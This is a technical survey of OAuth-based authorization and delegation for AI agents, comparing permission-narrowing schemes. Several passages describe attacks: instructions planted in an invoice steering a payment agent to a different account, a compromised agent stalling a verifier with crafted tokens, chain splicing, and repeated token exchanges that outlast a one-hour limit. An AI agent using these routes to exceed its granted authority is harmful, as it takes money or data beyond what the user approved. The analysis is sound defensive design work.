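*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, May 2023) extends OAuth so that a client can describe the permission it wants as structured data. This data can have separate fields for amounts and folders, which scope strings lack. The RFC gives two examples of requests that need this structure. One is a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant, and the other is read access to one directory together with write access to one file.

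### Ana's grant as authorization details

The client sends a parameter named `authorization_details`. It contains a list of objects in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Each object has a `type`, which determines what other fields it may contain. The extension defines five optional fields that many services can share: `locations` (the address of the service), `actions`, `datatypes`, `identifier` (one specific resource) and `privileges`. A service can add fields of its own. Ana's grant might look like this:

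```json
[
  {
    "type": "folder_access",
    "locations": ["https://files.example.com/"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "folder": "/finance/2026/"
  },
  {
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "locations": ["https://pay.example.com/"],
    "actions": ["pay"],
    "max_amount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "500.00"}
  }
]
```

In this example, the file store defines `folder` and the payment service defines `max_amount`. Ana's one-hour limit does not appear because the token has its own expiry time.

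The authorization server must reject an object with an unknown type or field. If the orchestrator wrote `maximum` instead of `max_amount`, a server that ignored unknown fields would issue a token with no limit on the amount.

An object grants every combination of the values it lists. If it lists the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `contacts` and `photos`, the client may read and write both contacts and photos. A client that wants only to read contacts and write photos must send a separate object for each, and the request then covers the permissions in both. Ana's grant likewise needs two objects, because a single one would also let the agent read her payment history.

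A client may send scopes and authorization details in the same request, and each service decides how the two combine. If the orchestrator's token also has the scope `payments:create`, and the payment service treats that scope as a separate permission, the agent can pay any amount despite a limit in the authorization details. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that each service use only one of the two forms.

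### Comparing two objects

An authorization server has to compare permissions whenever a client asks for a token with less than the owner approved. The editors of the extension raised this problem with the OAuth working group in April 2021. Their slides, *Rich Authorization Requests* (Campbell, Richer and Lodderstedt, 2021), note that a simple set comparison mostly works for scopes, even though some scopes include others. For JSON objects they show a series of pairs that each need a different rule:

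| Difference between the two objects | How they compare |
|---|---|
| One allows `read`, the other `read` and `write` | The longer list is wider |
| One allows `read`, the other `write` | `write` may include `read` |
| One leaves out the location and data type | Depends on the server's defaults |
| One adds an identifier | The addition narrows the permission to one resource |
| One request has an extra object | The server must work out which objects to compare |
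| The objects have unrelated fields | Impossible to tell without the service's definitions |

Adding something to an object can therefore widen the permission, narrow it or leave it unchanged. Adding a second action would widen Ana's file access, while adding an identifier for one file would narrow it.

Similar fields can also mean different things. The sample payment in the extension has an `instructedAmount` of 123.50 euros, which is the exact sum to transfer, but Ana's `max_amount` is an upper limit. Replacing 500 with 200 narrows a permission if the numbers are upper limits, but if they are exact sums, neither permission covers the other. The sample also writes the amount as text, and a program that compares amounts as text would rank "1000.00" below "500.00" because 1 comes before 5.

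The slides discuss a general comparison of JSON objects but note that it would make assumptions about how services design their interfaces. The editors instead proposed to give examples and leave the comparison rule to whoever defines each type. Section 6.1 of the finished extension does this. Lodderstedt and colleagues state that there is no standardized way to compare two arbitrary requests, and that a server should not rely on simple object comparison in most cases.

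In the main example, a bank customer has let a client list her accounts, see balances and transactions, and make a payment. The client then requests a token that can only list accounts. The server checks that the grant contains an object of type `account_information`, that its approved actions include `list_accounts`, and that the customer has already approved every location in the request. Another service might need an extra rule that `write` covers `read`, or that the privilege `admin` covers everything.

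A missing field can mean different things in different services. In the bank example, the client may ask for a payment token with an object that contains only the type and the location. This requests everything the grant allows at that location, so the amount and payee still come from the grant. In Asor's draft, a missing limit means there is no limit. Which convention applies must be clear before a verifier can compare permissions.

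Leaving the comparison rule to each type is reasonable when one company runs both the authorization server and the service. Campbell and colleagues suggested that general-purpose servers could accept plug-in code for each type. This approach is harder for an enforcement point in front of many tools from different makers, because it would need correct comparison code for each tool.

### A fixed set of constraint types

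Niyikiza avoids the problem by defining a single type of authorization details that can describe any tool, with comparison rules that do not depend on what the tool does. The draft is an individual proposal, and version 01, from June 2026, was still the latest in October. Each token lists the tools an agent may call and sets a constraint on each argument. Ana's grant would look like this:

```json
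{
  "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
  "tools": {
    "read_file": {
      "path": {"constraint_type": "path_containment",
               "root": "/finance/2026"}
    },
    "pay_invoice": {
      "invoice": {"constraint_type": "wildcard"},
      "amount": {"constraint_type": "range", "max": 500}
    }
  }
}
```

The draft has nine core constraint types. (`path_containment` is not one of them, but Niyikiza uses it to show how others could add a type.)

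| Type | Values it accepts | What a child of the same type must do |
|---|---|---|
| `exact` | One value | Keep the same value |
| `range` | Numbers between two optional bounds | Keep every bound or tighten it |
| `one_of` | The listed values | List only values from the parent's list |
| `not_one_of` | Everything except the listed values | Exclude at least what the parent excludes |
| `contains` | Lists that include every required element | Require at least what the parent requires |
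| `subset` | Lists made up only of allowed elements | Allow only elements that the parent allows |
| `wildcard` | Any value | Nothing, since the two are identical |
| `all` | Values that meet every clause | Have a separate clause, at least as strict, for each parent clause |
| `any` | Values that meet at least one clause | Have only clauses that some parent clause covers |

The types `contains` and `subset` are easy to confuse. For an email tool, `contains` could require every message to go to the auditor, possibly among others, while `subset` could limit the recipients to Ana's colleagues. To narrow these limits, a child adds names to the `contains` list or removes names from the `subset` list.

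A child may sometimes use a different type from its parent. Any type may replace a wildcard, and an `exact` value may replace a `range` or a `one_of` that includes it. Nine types make 81 possible pairs of parent and child, of which 19 can pass under these rules. An enforcement point must refuse the other 62, along with any constraint type it does not recognize.

Each rule compares only numbers and finite lists, so the check always reaches an answer. Niyikiza also requires any two implementations to reach the same answer, but the wording of the `range` rule may not quite ensure this. A bound can include or exclude its end value, and the draft lets a child exclude an end value that its parent includes, but not the reverse. The draft's example covers only equal bounds, so it is unclear whether a parent that accepts only amounts above 0 can have a child that accepts amounts of 1 or more. The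 child's range is narrower, but its bound includes the end value and the parent's does not, so one implementation might accept the child and another refuse it.

People can add types through a public registry. Each new type needs a comparison procedure that is sound, always finishes, and gives the same answer in every implementation, but the procedure need not be complete. The registration must also list which core types the new type may replace or be replaced by, and enforcement points refuse any unlisted pair.

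### Arguments that the grant does not name

Once a token limits any argument of a tool, a request must contain exactly the arguments the token names, because the issuer is assumed to have considered only those. Niyikiza calls this the closed-world mode.

Suppose the payment tool has an optional `payee_account` argument that replaces the supplier's account on file, and Ana's token does not mention it. An attacker who plants instructions in an invoice could get the payer to enter a different account, and the payment would still be under 500 euros. In closed-world mode, the enforcement point refuses the request because the token does not name `payee_account`.

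The same rule explains why a child may not add an argument, even with a strict limit. Suppose the orchestrator wants every payment by the payer to carry the memo "Q3", and adds a `memo` argument with that exact value:

| Request | Parent names `invoice` and `amount` | Child also names `memo` |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 17, 150 euros | Allowed | Refused, because the memo is missing |
| Invoice 17, 150 euros, memo "Q3" | Refused, because the parent does not name a memo | Allowed |

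No request satisfies both tokens, even though the extra condition looks like a restriction. The parent therefore does not cover the child, and the enforcement point rejects the chain. For the same reason, it rejects a chain in which the child drops an argument. A child may add arguments only if the parent has no constraints on the tool.

Asor instead lets a child add a limit on something the parent does not mention, because the parent places no limit on it. Either convention is consistent on its own, but a verifier that mixed them could accept a child under one and check its requests under the other.

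The closed-world rule is awkward for tools with optional arguments. A wildcard accepts any value, but the argument still has to be present, so Ana must decide whether payments always have a memo or never have one. The payment service could avoid this problem by offering two tools with different names, one with a memo and one without. The rule also creates maintenance work, because if the service adds a required argument to a tool, every existing token with constraints on that tool stops working until someone issues a new one.

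### Valid children that the rules refuse

Suppose Ana's grant writes the amount limit as an `all` with two clauses, at most 500 and at least 1, and the payer needs to pay exactly 200 euros. The orchestrator can write this in three ways:

| Child's limit | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `exact` 200 | Refused | An `exact` may not replace an `all` |
| `all` of (exactly 200) | Refused | One clause may not match two parent clauses |
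| `all` of (exactly 200) and (exactly 200) | Accepted | Each parent clause has its own match |

All three allow the same payments. The second fails only because the draft requires a different child clause for each parent clause.

Soundness does not depend on this requirement. If 200 meets every clause in the child, and each parent clause covers some child clause, then 200 meets every parent clause, even if two of them cover the same child clause. Removing the requirement would make the check more complete. It would also make the check simpler, because the verifier could match each parent clause separately.

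With the requirement, the verifier has to find an assignment of child clauses to parent clauses. Niyikiza's sample algorithm tries one assignment and goes back to try another if it fails, which can take a very long time. Suppose the parent has eleven clauses that say "at most 100", followed by one that says "exactly 5", and the child has twelve clauses that say "at most 50". Every child clause matches each of the first eleven parent clauses, and none matches the last. The algorithm goes through 12 × 11 × ... × 2 assignments, about 479 million, before it rejects the child. A compromised agent with an unrestricted argument could derive both tokens itself and use them to stall an enforcement point. The draft allows programmers to use a faster matching algorithm, such as Hopcroft–Karp, and they would be wise to do so.

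The `any` type has a different gap. Suppose the parent accepts amounts from 0 to 100 or from 100 to 500, and the child accepts 50 to 200. The parent's clauses together cover 0 to 500, but the check refuses the child because neither clause alone covers the child's whole range. The SPKI check has the same weakness with "read q2 or q3". For the amounts, the orchestrator can avoid the refusal by splitting the child's range into 50 to 100 and 100 to 200, since each part fits within one parent clause.

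A more general solution works when the parent's constraint is an `all`. The child copies every parent clause and adds its own. For example, suppose Ana excludes supplier A, and the orchestrator wants the payer to deal only with suppliers B and C. The check rejects a child that uses a `one_of` listing B and C, because a `one_of` may not replace a `not_one_of`. But if Ana's grant puts the exclusion inside an `all`, the child can be an `all` of (not A) and (B or C), which passes the check and allows exactly B and C.

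The same method works for any narrower limit that the constraint types can express, because adding the parent's clauses to a limit that already lies within them does not change what it permits. If the check refuses one description of a permission, the orchestrator can use another that the check will accept. The check's incompleteness is therefore inconvenient, but it does not force the orchestrator to pass on more authority than the payer needs. One drawback is that tokens grow with each delegation, and the recommended maximum is 64 kilobytes per token. Another is that the issuer must start with an `all`, even for a single clause, because a child may not replace a plain `range` or `not_one_of` with an `all`.

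### Evidence that the rules are sound

Niyikiza describes the comparison rules as new, while the rest of the draft relies on established cryptography and validation methods. Niyikiza reports three efforts to verify the rules. The first uses Alloy, a program that exhaustively searches small cases, to look for errors in the rules about sets. The second uses Z3, a solver for logical formulas, to check the numeric and structural rules. The third runs randomly generated tests on a Rust implementation from Tenuo, Niyikiza's company.

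All three efforts were still in progress in version 01. Its only reported result is that the Alloy search had found no errors so far. It gives no result from Z3, although Ana's 500-euro limit depends on the numeric rules.

Unlike the search, a short argument on paper covers cases of any size. For the simple types, each rule compares the values that the two constraints accept. For instance, if every value in the child's `one_of` list is also in the parent's, the parent accepts every value the child accepts. A value that meets an `all` in the child meets all of the child's clauses, including the ones that match the parent's clauses, so it meets the parent's `all` too. A value that meets an `any` in the child meets at least one clause, and some parent clause covers that one, so the value meets the parent's `any`. For nested clauses, the same reasoning applies from the innermost ones outward.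 Parent and child name the same arguments, so a request whose arguments all meet the child's limits also meets the parent's.

This leaves mistakes in the code as the larger risk. Niyikiza tells programmers to test every pair of types and refuse any pair the rules do not permit. The code that compares tokens and the code that checks requests also need to treat values the same way. If only the first considers the number 200 equal to the text "200", a child token could allow a request that its parent refuses.

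### Paths and prefixes

Asor's draft has a `prefix` constraint, which requires a value to begin with a given string. The draft gives examples of how to compare maximums, minimums, lists and ranks (ordered levels such as none, internal and any), but not prefixes. The natural rule is that the child's prefix must begin with the parent's. This rule is sound and complete for comparing strings, but a rule that is sound for strings can still be unsound for the files they refer to.

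Prefix matching is a poor fit for file paths. An agent limited to the prefix `/finance/2026` can also read `/finance/2026-private`, which is a different folder. Adding a slash to the end of the prefix solves this, much as keeping the dot does in Asor's rule for scope wildcards. But the slash does not stop a request for `/finance/2026/../hr`, which resolves to `/finance/hr`.

Niyikiza's `path_containment` type first resolves `.` and `..` and removes repeated slashes. It then compares the paths one folder name at a time, so `2026` and `2026-private` do not match.

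| Requested path | Prefix `/finance/2026` | Prefix `/finance/2026/` | Path containment under `/finance/2026` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/finance/2026/q3/report.pdf` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `/finance/2026-private/report.pdf` | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| `/finance/2026/../hr/report.pdf` | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| `/finance//2026/q3/report.pdf` | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

The last row shows a smaller problem with prefixes. Most file systems treat a double slash as a single one, so the agent is asking for a file it is allowed to read, but the text of the path does not match the prefix.

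The verifier must simplify paths both when it compares tokens and when it checks a request. If it simplifies them only when checking requests, the orchestrator could give the reader a token for the prefix `/finance/2026/../hr/`, and the verifier would accept that prefix as falling under `/finance/2026/`.

Simplifying a path's text is still not enough if the file store interprets paths differently. The store might decode `%2e%2e` into two dots after the check, or a folder under `/finance/2026/` might contain a link to the personnel files. Niyikiza leaves this to the tool, which must resolve each request to the right resource. A carefully designed file store would refuse any path not already in its simplest form, follow any links, and then check that the file lies in the permitted folder.

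The registration for `path_containment` lets a child replace a folder with one exact file inside it, but not with a `one_of` list of files. To limit the reader to two reports, an orchestrator would again need a parent that uses `all`.

### Comparing whole policies

Niyikiza's constraints apply to each argument separately, so the limit on one argument cannot depend on the value of another. Ana would have to issue two tokens to allow payments of up to 500 euros to supplier A and up to 200 euros to supplier B, because each token can list the payment tool only once, with one limit on the supplier and another on the amount.

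Policy languages can express such combinations. Niyikiza allows for extension types based on these languages and mentions Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, as a candidate. The draft warns that such an extension must define how to tell that one policy is at least as restrictive as another, not only how to decide whether a single request is allowed.

One way is to search for a counterexample. Software translates both policies into logical formulas and asks a solver for a request r that satisfies

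C(r) ∧ ¬P(r)

where C(r) means that the child allows r and ¬P(r) means that the parent does not. If no such request exists, the parent covers the child. For the child with a range of 50 to 200 and the parent with 0 to 100 or 100 to 500, no amount satisfies the formula, so the solver accepts the child that the token draft refuses. If the child's limit were 600 euros, the solver could return a payment of 550 as a counterexample, which would also help a developer find the mistake.

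Amazon has used this method for its cloud policies for years. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano, Cook and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool, Zelkova, that translates the policies into formulas and compares what they allow. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but Amazon was already running Zelkova many millions of times a day. A solver also handles denials correctly. It would reject a child that drops the payroll denial, unless that child can read only the third-quarter folder.

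Cedar's designers chose its features to support this kind of analysis. Cutler, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report in *Cedar* that the language's policies have a sound and complete translation into logic, so the solver reports a difference between two policies exactly when one exists. Loops would make such a translation much harder, and the language has none.

A solver is less convenient inside an enforcement point. If it runs out of time, the safe response is to refuse the child token, but an enforcement point with a faster computer or a longer time limit might accept the same token. This would violate the requirement in Niyikiza's registry that every implementation give the same answer. The draft mentions proof-carrying tokens as one possible mechanism. The agent that derives the child token would run the solver and attach a proof, and the enforcement point would only check the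 proof, which is usually much quicker.

Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, is harder to compare. In IETF's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), a draft framework from July, Rego policies replace scopes as the main way to authorize agents. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization*, define how an agent proposes such a policy within its authorization details. For Ana's payments it might contain this rule:

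```
allow if {
  input.action == "pay"
  input.amount <= 500
}
```

The authorization server checks that the policy has valid syntax and contains no dangerous operations, such as calls to outside websites. It also checks that the agent may request the `actions` and `locations` it declares alongside the policy. Liu and colleagues call this an approximate upper bound because the server does not analyze the whole policy. If the orchestrator changed 500 to 600, both declared fields would stay the same and the request would still pass this check. The server may apply other approval rules, including limits on amounts, but the draft does not define how to compare two Rego policies.

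The same group's drafts on delegation depend on such a comparison. The March draft, *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), requires each delegated policy to be equal to or more restrictive than the one before it, but gives no method for checking this. The June version, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the requirement and leaves the method to each implementation. It notes that comparing policies in an expressive language may take too much computation or even be undecidable, meaning that no program can always find the answer. A resource server may then rely on the authorization server's signature as evidence that the latter has already made the comparison.

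That signature may suggest more checking than the authorization server has done. Before the server issues a delegated token, the June draft requires it to check, among other things, that the new scope is a subset of the old one, but doesn't require it to compare policies.

The draft's own example contains a mistake that is easy to miss. Agent A gives agent B a policy that allows only the action `cart_op`. Agent B then gives agent C a policy that allows `inventory_check` for item 123. The second policy allows a request that the first refuses, even though it looks narrower because it names a single item. A solver would return that request as a counterexample. The scope version of the example has a similar problem, because a plain set comparison would reject its narrowing of `cart:read inventory:read` to `inventory:read:item:123`.

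A resource server could avoid comparing Rego policies by testing each request against every policy in the chain. In the example, it would refuse agent C's inventory check because agent B's policy does not allow it. But the chain's earliest record is agent A's delegation to agent B, so the server would still have to obtain the policy that the user approved for agent A.

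## Narrowing through an authorization server

A resource server that receives the last token in a chain may not have the policy the owner first approved. The authorization server is more likely to have it, because it issued the first token. An agent that needs a narrower token for a helper can send its own token to that server and request one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the usual protocol for this.

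### A token for the reader

Suppose Ana's orchestrator has an access token with the scope `files.read.finance.y2026.*` and wants the reader to see only the third quarter. It sends the authorization server these parameters:

| Parameter | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Token exchange | Identifies the kind of request |
| `subject_token` | The orchestrator's access token | Shows that the request is on Ana's behalf |
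| `actor_token` | A token that identifies the reader | Names the agent that will use the new token |
| `resource` | https://files.example.com/ | Names the service |
| `scope` | `files.read.finance.y2026.q3.*` | Describes the permission it wants |

Only the first two and a parameter for the subject token's type are mandatory. The orchestrator normally also proves its own identity. If a server doesn't require this proof, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

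The server validates both tokens, applies its policy and returns a new token. It might contain these fields, which the standard calls claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://as.example.com",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com/",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "scope": "files.read.finance.y2026.q3.*",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reader",
    "act": {"sub": "orchestrator"}
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` claim names Ana, whose authority the token carries. The outer `act` claim names the reader as the current actor, and the inner one names the orchestrator as an earlier actor. If the orchestrator had sent no actor token, the new token would name only Ana, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation.

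The orchestrator's token may also contain a `may_act` claim, which names a party allowed to act for Ana. If the claim names the reader, the server can refuse to issue a token to any other agent. But the claim only identifies a party, so it can't limit the reader to one folder or to half an hour.

### What the standard leaves to policy

Token Exchange has no rule that the new scope must lie within the old one. OAuth forbids a client to add scopes when it refreshes a token, but in a token exchange the client requests the scope it wants and the server decides according to its own policy. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short token lifetimes to protect against abuse, but they set no limit for either. A server could comply with the standard and still give the reader a token for the payroll folder.

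One likely reason for this freedom is that clients often exchange a token to reach a different service. A website might exchange the token it received from a user for one that its backend database accepts. The database may use different scope strings, so an authorization server that compared scope names would reject legitimate requests.

The standard's own examples make a permission last longer. In the delegation example, the scope stays the same, but the new token expires 3,550 seconds, almost an hour, after the token it came from. If Ana's server did this, an agent could get around her one-hour limit. An agent whose token expires at 11:00 could exchange it at 10:55 for one that lasts until 11:55, and then repeat the exchange. In *AuthZEN Binding for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an Internet-Draft from August, Gazitt (2026) warns about this and recommends that no new token outlast the token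 the client exchanged.

Gazitt also observes that the standard leaves the decision to a policy it doesn't define. In the draft, the authorization server consults a separate policy service through AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation standard for such queries. For the reader's token, the server checks whether Ana may have a token of this kind for the file store, whether the reader may obtain it, and whether Ana may have the scope. If the policy service rejects Ana or the reader, the server refuses the request. If the service rejects only some scopes, the server issues a token with the rest.

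This procedure makes the decision explicit, but it is not quite a subset check, because the policy service checks the requested scope against Ana's access, not the orchestrator's. Suppose Ana can open the payroll folder but left it out of her grant. If a compromised orchestrator requests the payroll scope for the reader, the policy service may correctly report that Ana has that access. Gazitt argues that repeated exchanges can't broaden authority, because each is subject to policy and limited to what the server would otherwise grant. But that limit may be much wider than Ana's grant. To enforce the grant, the server also needs to compare the requested scope with the scope of the orchestrator's token.

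### Why a record of the chain does not limit it

The nested `act` claims list every agent that has handled the permission, but Jones and colleagues require a service to base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. The entries for earlier actors are for information only, and they contain identities but no scopes or expiry times.

If the payer has a limit of 200 euros and obtains a token for a helper with a limit of 400, the payment service receives only the helper's limit and the agents' names. It cannot find the payer's limit from these, even if it reads every name.

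*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would make these records consistent across several types of token. The draft recommends that services handling sensitive requests check whether the current actor may act for the user. It gives earlier actors no standard role in that decision and leaves local policy to decide who may act for whom and with what scope.

The record can also be false. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, describes an attack called chain splicing, disclosed on the OAuth group's mailing list in February 2026. A compromised agent submits a subject token from one job and an actor token from another. For example, it might combine Ana's finance token with the identity token of a travel agent that works for Ben. The server then signs a token that shows Ana's authority passing to the travel agent, although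 no such delegation took place. Sweeney proposes issuing a signed receipt for each delegation, with the receipt identifying both tokens and both agents.

### Overlap in cloud platforms

Amazon and Google let a program narrow its access without comparing two permissions. In AWS, a program that takes on a role can attach a session policy, and its temporary credentials then allow only what both the role's policy and the session policy allow. With Google's Token Exchange, a program sends its access token with a set of rules, called a credential access boundary, and receives a downscoped token for Cloud Storage. Each rule names a storage bucket and the most that the new token may do there. A rule can also limit the token to objects whose names begin with certain text.

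Suppose Ana's company keeps its files with Amazon, and the orchestrator's role can read everything under finance/2026/. The orchestrator requests credentials for the reader with a session policy that allows reading and deleting under finance/2026/q3/.

| Request | Role's policy | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read finance/2026/q3/report.pdf | Allows it | Allows it | Allowed |
| Delete finance/2026/q3/report.pdf | Does not allow it | Allows it | Refused |
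| Read finance/2026/q2/report.pdf | Allows it | Does not allow it | Refused |

The effective permission is to read under finance/2026/q3/. The orchestrator's excess request for delete permission has no effect. As an exception, Amazon does not apply the session policy's limits to access that a policy on the storage bucket grants directly to the session.

The guarantee also depends on the starting credential. If the orchestrator's role can read the entire bucket, an overly broad session policy can pass all of that access to the reader, even if Ana meant to allow less. Neither company's mechanism can narrow a permission at the other's service.

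### Cross App Access

Many companies use an identity provider, a service through which employees sign in to all their work applications. The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant, also known as Cross App Access, lets this provider arrange access between applications. It is now an extension of the Model Context Protocol.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) outlines the procedure. If Ana has already signed in, the orchestrator can send proof of her sign-in to the identity provider, which returns a signed grant addressed to the file store's authorization server. The orchestrator presents the grant to that server and receives an access token, without Ana having to sign in again.

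The identity provider can approve part of the requested scope, and the file store's server then determines what Ana's identity can do there. The orchestrator may also leave the scope blank. In an example from Gazitt, a client requests no scope, and the identity provider's policy service supplies `files.read` with a lifetime of 300 seconds.

A subset check isn't possible at the start of this procedure, because the proof of sign-in establishes who Ana is but not what she has allowed an agent to do. Company policy takes the place of her grant. This suits an employer that wants to control its employees' agents centrally, but it gives Ana little protection if the policy lets every agent in the accounts department read every finance file. McGuinness notes that the specification also defers the rules for validating a delegation to a particular agent.

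### Transaction tokens

A service that accepts an agent's request often consists of many smaller programs. If the payment service passes the payer's access token to each of them, a copy may end up in a log file, where an attacker could find it and use it for another payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which is valid only briefly and for a single transaction.

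For an invoice of 180 euros, the transaction token could include that amount, Ana's identity and a transaction number. An attacker who found the token could not use it as an access token, change the amount to 480 euros or start another payment. The recommendation also applies to an agent's tools. A tool that calls another service should exchange the token it received and never forward it.

A transaction token service inside the organization sets the scope. The draft specification does not define the policy for issuing the first transaction token, but according to Gazitt, the draft requires the service to check that a program is authorized for the values it requests. Gazitt would check each scope against both the user's authority and the program's.

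The specification is stricter about replacements. A program that exchanges one transaction token for another may not expand the scope or change the user, the audience or the transaction number, and no policy can waive this. Unlike general Token Exchange, transaction tokens therefore have a mandatory subset rule, but it applies only from the first replacement onward. A fixed rule is easier to write for these tokens because they stay inside one organization and concern a single transaction.

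### Delegations in a central graph

Ibrahim and Li record delegations in a central graph rather than in tokens. The graph shows which files each person may open, which agents act for whom, and where each agent is working. An enforcement point checks the graph whenever an agent makes a request.

In Ana's case, the graph would connect Ana to the orchestrator for one hour and the orchestrator to the reader. It would also place the reader's session in a scope for the third-quarter folder. The reader may open a file there only if all three of these conditions hold:

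- Ana may open the file herself.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from Ana to the reader.
- The reader has an active session in the file's scope or in a wider scope that contains it.

Ibrahim and Li prove that every access the system grants to an agent meets these conditions for at least one person. So if Ana removes her delegation to the orchestrator, the reader loses access too, unless another chain leads to it. Adding agents to the graph never changes what people themselves can access.

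The theorem does not guarantee narrowing at each step, because it does not require the reader's session to lie within the orchestrator's scope. If the orchestrator had a session only for 2026 and someone gave the reader one for all of /finance/, the reader could open every finance file that Ana can. As with Gazitt's proposal, the proven limit is the user's own access, and the component that creates sessions would have to enforce the narrower grant.

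To measure the added delay, Ibrahim and Li added agents to models of Google Drive and Slack in OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system. Each test consisted of 1,000 operations, a fifth of which recorded new delegations and sessions. In the largest Drive model, with about 786,000 relations, the median time for a check rose from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The average more than doubled, which means some checks became much slower. Recording a delegation typically took between 4 and 10 milliseconds. These times are short compared with the seconds a language model may take to choose an action. But the tests ran on one computer with synthetic data, so they are weak evidence of how the system would perform with a distant server.

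### Whether to involve a server at every step

Sweeney's July draft makes a strong case for keeping a server involved. In its design, a delegation server stores the user's OAuth tokens and never shows them to an agent. The agent receives a delegation token instead, which it sends to the server with each request. The server checks the token, calls the outside service and returns only the answer. A prompt injection can therefore misuse the agent's current permission but can't steal the user's OAuth tokens.

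When one agent delegates to another, the authorization server in Sweeney's draft must check that the new permission is a strict subset of the old one. Read literally, this rule prevents an agent from passing on all of its authority, although an ordinary coverage rule would allow it. The draft does not define how to compare two permissions, so each implementation would need its own rules for comparing operations, resources and limits.

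The main advantage of a central server is fast revocation. If Ana revokes the orchestrator's permission, Sweeney gives the server one second to invalidate that token and five seconds to invalidate every token derived from it. Token Exchange alone does not provide this, because it creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Many resource servers also validate tokens without contacting the issuer, so they could keep accepting the reader's token until it expires. Immediate revocation therefore requires a central check both when an agent obtains a token and when it uses one.

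A server can also apply the current policy. If Ana moves to another department at 10:20, the server can refuse an exchange at 10:30, even though the orchestrator's token has not expired. Gazitt treats a `may_act` claim only as advice to the policy service, because the claim reflects a decision made when the token was issued. Central records are also useful after an incident. Ibrahim and Li's graph can show which agents still have access to a person's files, which would be hard to work out from tokens scattered among many agents.

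As the number of agents grows, separate token requests from every sub-agent put a heavy load on the authorization server and slow down token issuance, as Song (2026) points out in *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab*. Song suggests that a leading agent request all the tokens at once before the task begins. This works for Ana's two helpers, because the orchestrator knows their jobs in advance, but it works less well when an agent discovers halfway through the task that it needs another agent.

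If the policy service is unreachable, Gazitt requires the authorization server to issue no token, so an outage stops all new delegations. An outage of Sweeney's server would stop all the agents' work, because every request passes through it. That server is also an attractive target for attackers because it holds the credentials of all its users.

Delegation is harder when agents belong to different organizations, because no single server has authority over all of them. Ibrahim and Li assume a central system that every agent can reach and trust. OAuth's alternative is identity chaining, in which one organization's server issues a signed grant and the other's exchanges it for a local token. Each server applies its own policy without relying on the other's decision. Sweeney objects that this preserves the user's identity across organizations but doesn't limit what each step may do.

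For payments within one company, the ability to stop an agent in seconds probably justifies the delay and the risk of an outage. But a token that its holder can narrow without a server may be more practical for an agent that starts dozens of short, read-only tasks, especially if the token expires within minutes.

### Standards work in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, approved a new charter for its OAuth group on June 4, 2026. IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026) now includes an item called "Complex Delegation", which covers authorization for automated agents, including those that work across several organizations. The charter assigns the group this work but doesn't choose a solution.

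IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) describe a meeting at which George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation. Fletcher, who had used Claude to find and sort the drafts, said that even these 32 were more than one person could process. He also argued that OAuth needs a more capable way to represent delegation than naming a user and a current actor.

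Participants disagreed about whether to extend OAuth or replace it. Dick Hardt, the editor of the original OAuth 2.0 framework, said at the meeting that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a separate protocol, which already had three deployments by June. Pieter Kasselman expected both kinds of work to continue, with small extensions to help existing systems soon and changes to the underlying infrastructure that could take nearly a decade.

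The general draft by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced further than most. It recommends ways to use existing standards for agents and identifies gaps in them. Another IETF group, which works on software identity in systems that span several environments, has adopted it, and a group document had replaced the original by September. This gives the work official backing, but it is not yet a standard. Several individual drafts address the missing rules more directly. For example, *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) uses Token Exchange to narrow an agent's authority without adding new claims.

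Companies have moved faster outside the IETF. In October 2026, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. Amazon had objected to Meta's assistant Muse signing in as the customer, and Poppy offers an alternative. A participating company publishes a file that tells agents how to connect. The customer signs in on the company's own page and decides whether the agent may view the account, make changes or both (Personal Agent Protocol, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*). The company then issues a session token that works only with the agent's cryptographic key (Help Net Security, *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps*, 2026).

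These choices are much coarser than Ana's grant. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, noted in October that the first draft offered only read-only and write access. An agent with write access to a payment account would have no 500-euro limit unless the company added one. Some products add finer limits. Descope's Envoy, for example, uses authorization details to let an agent place orders but not change payment methods.

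Poppy also has an extension for important actions, in which the company proposes a specific action, the customer approves that exact version, and the agent confirms it (Charles, 2026, *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*). This could limit each of Ana's approvals to one particular payment, but her agent would have to ask her every time.

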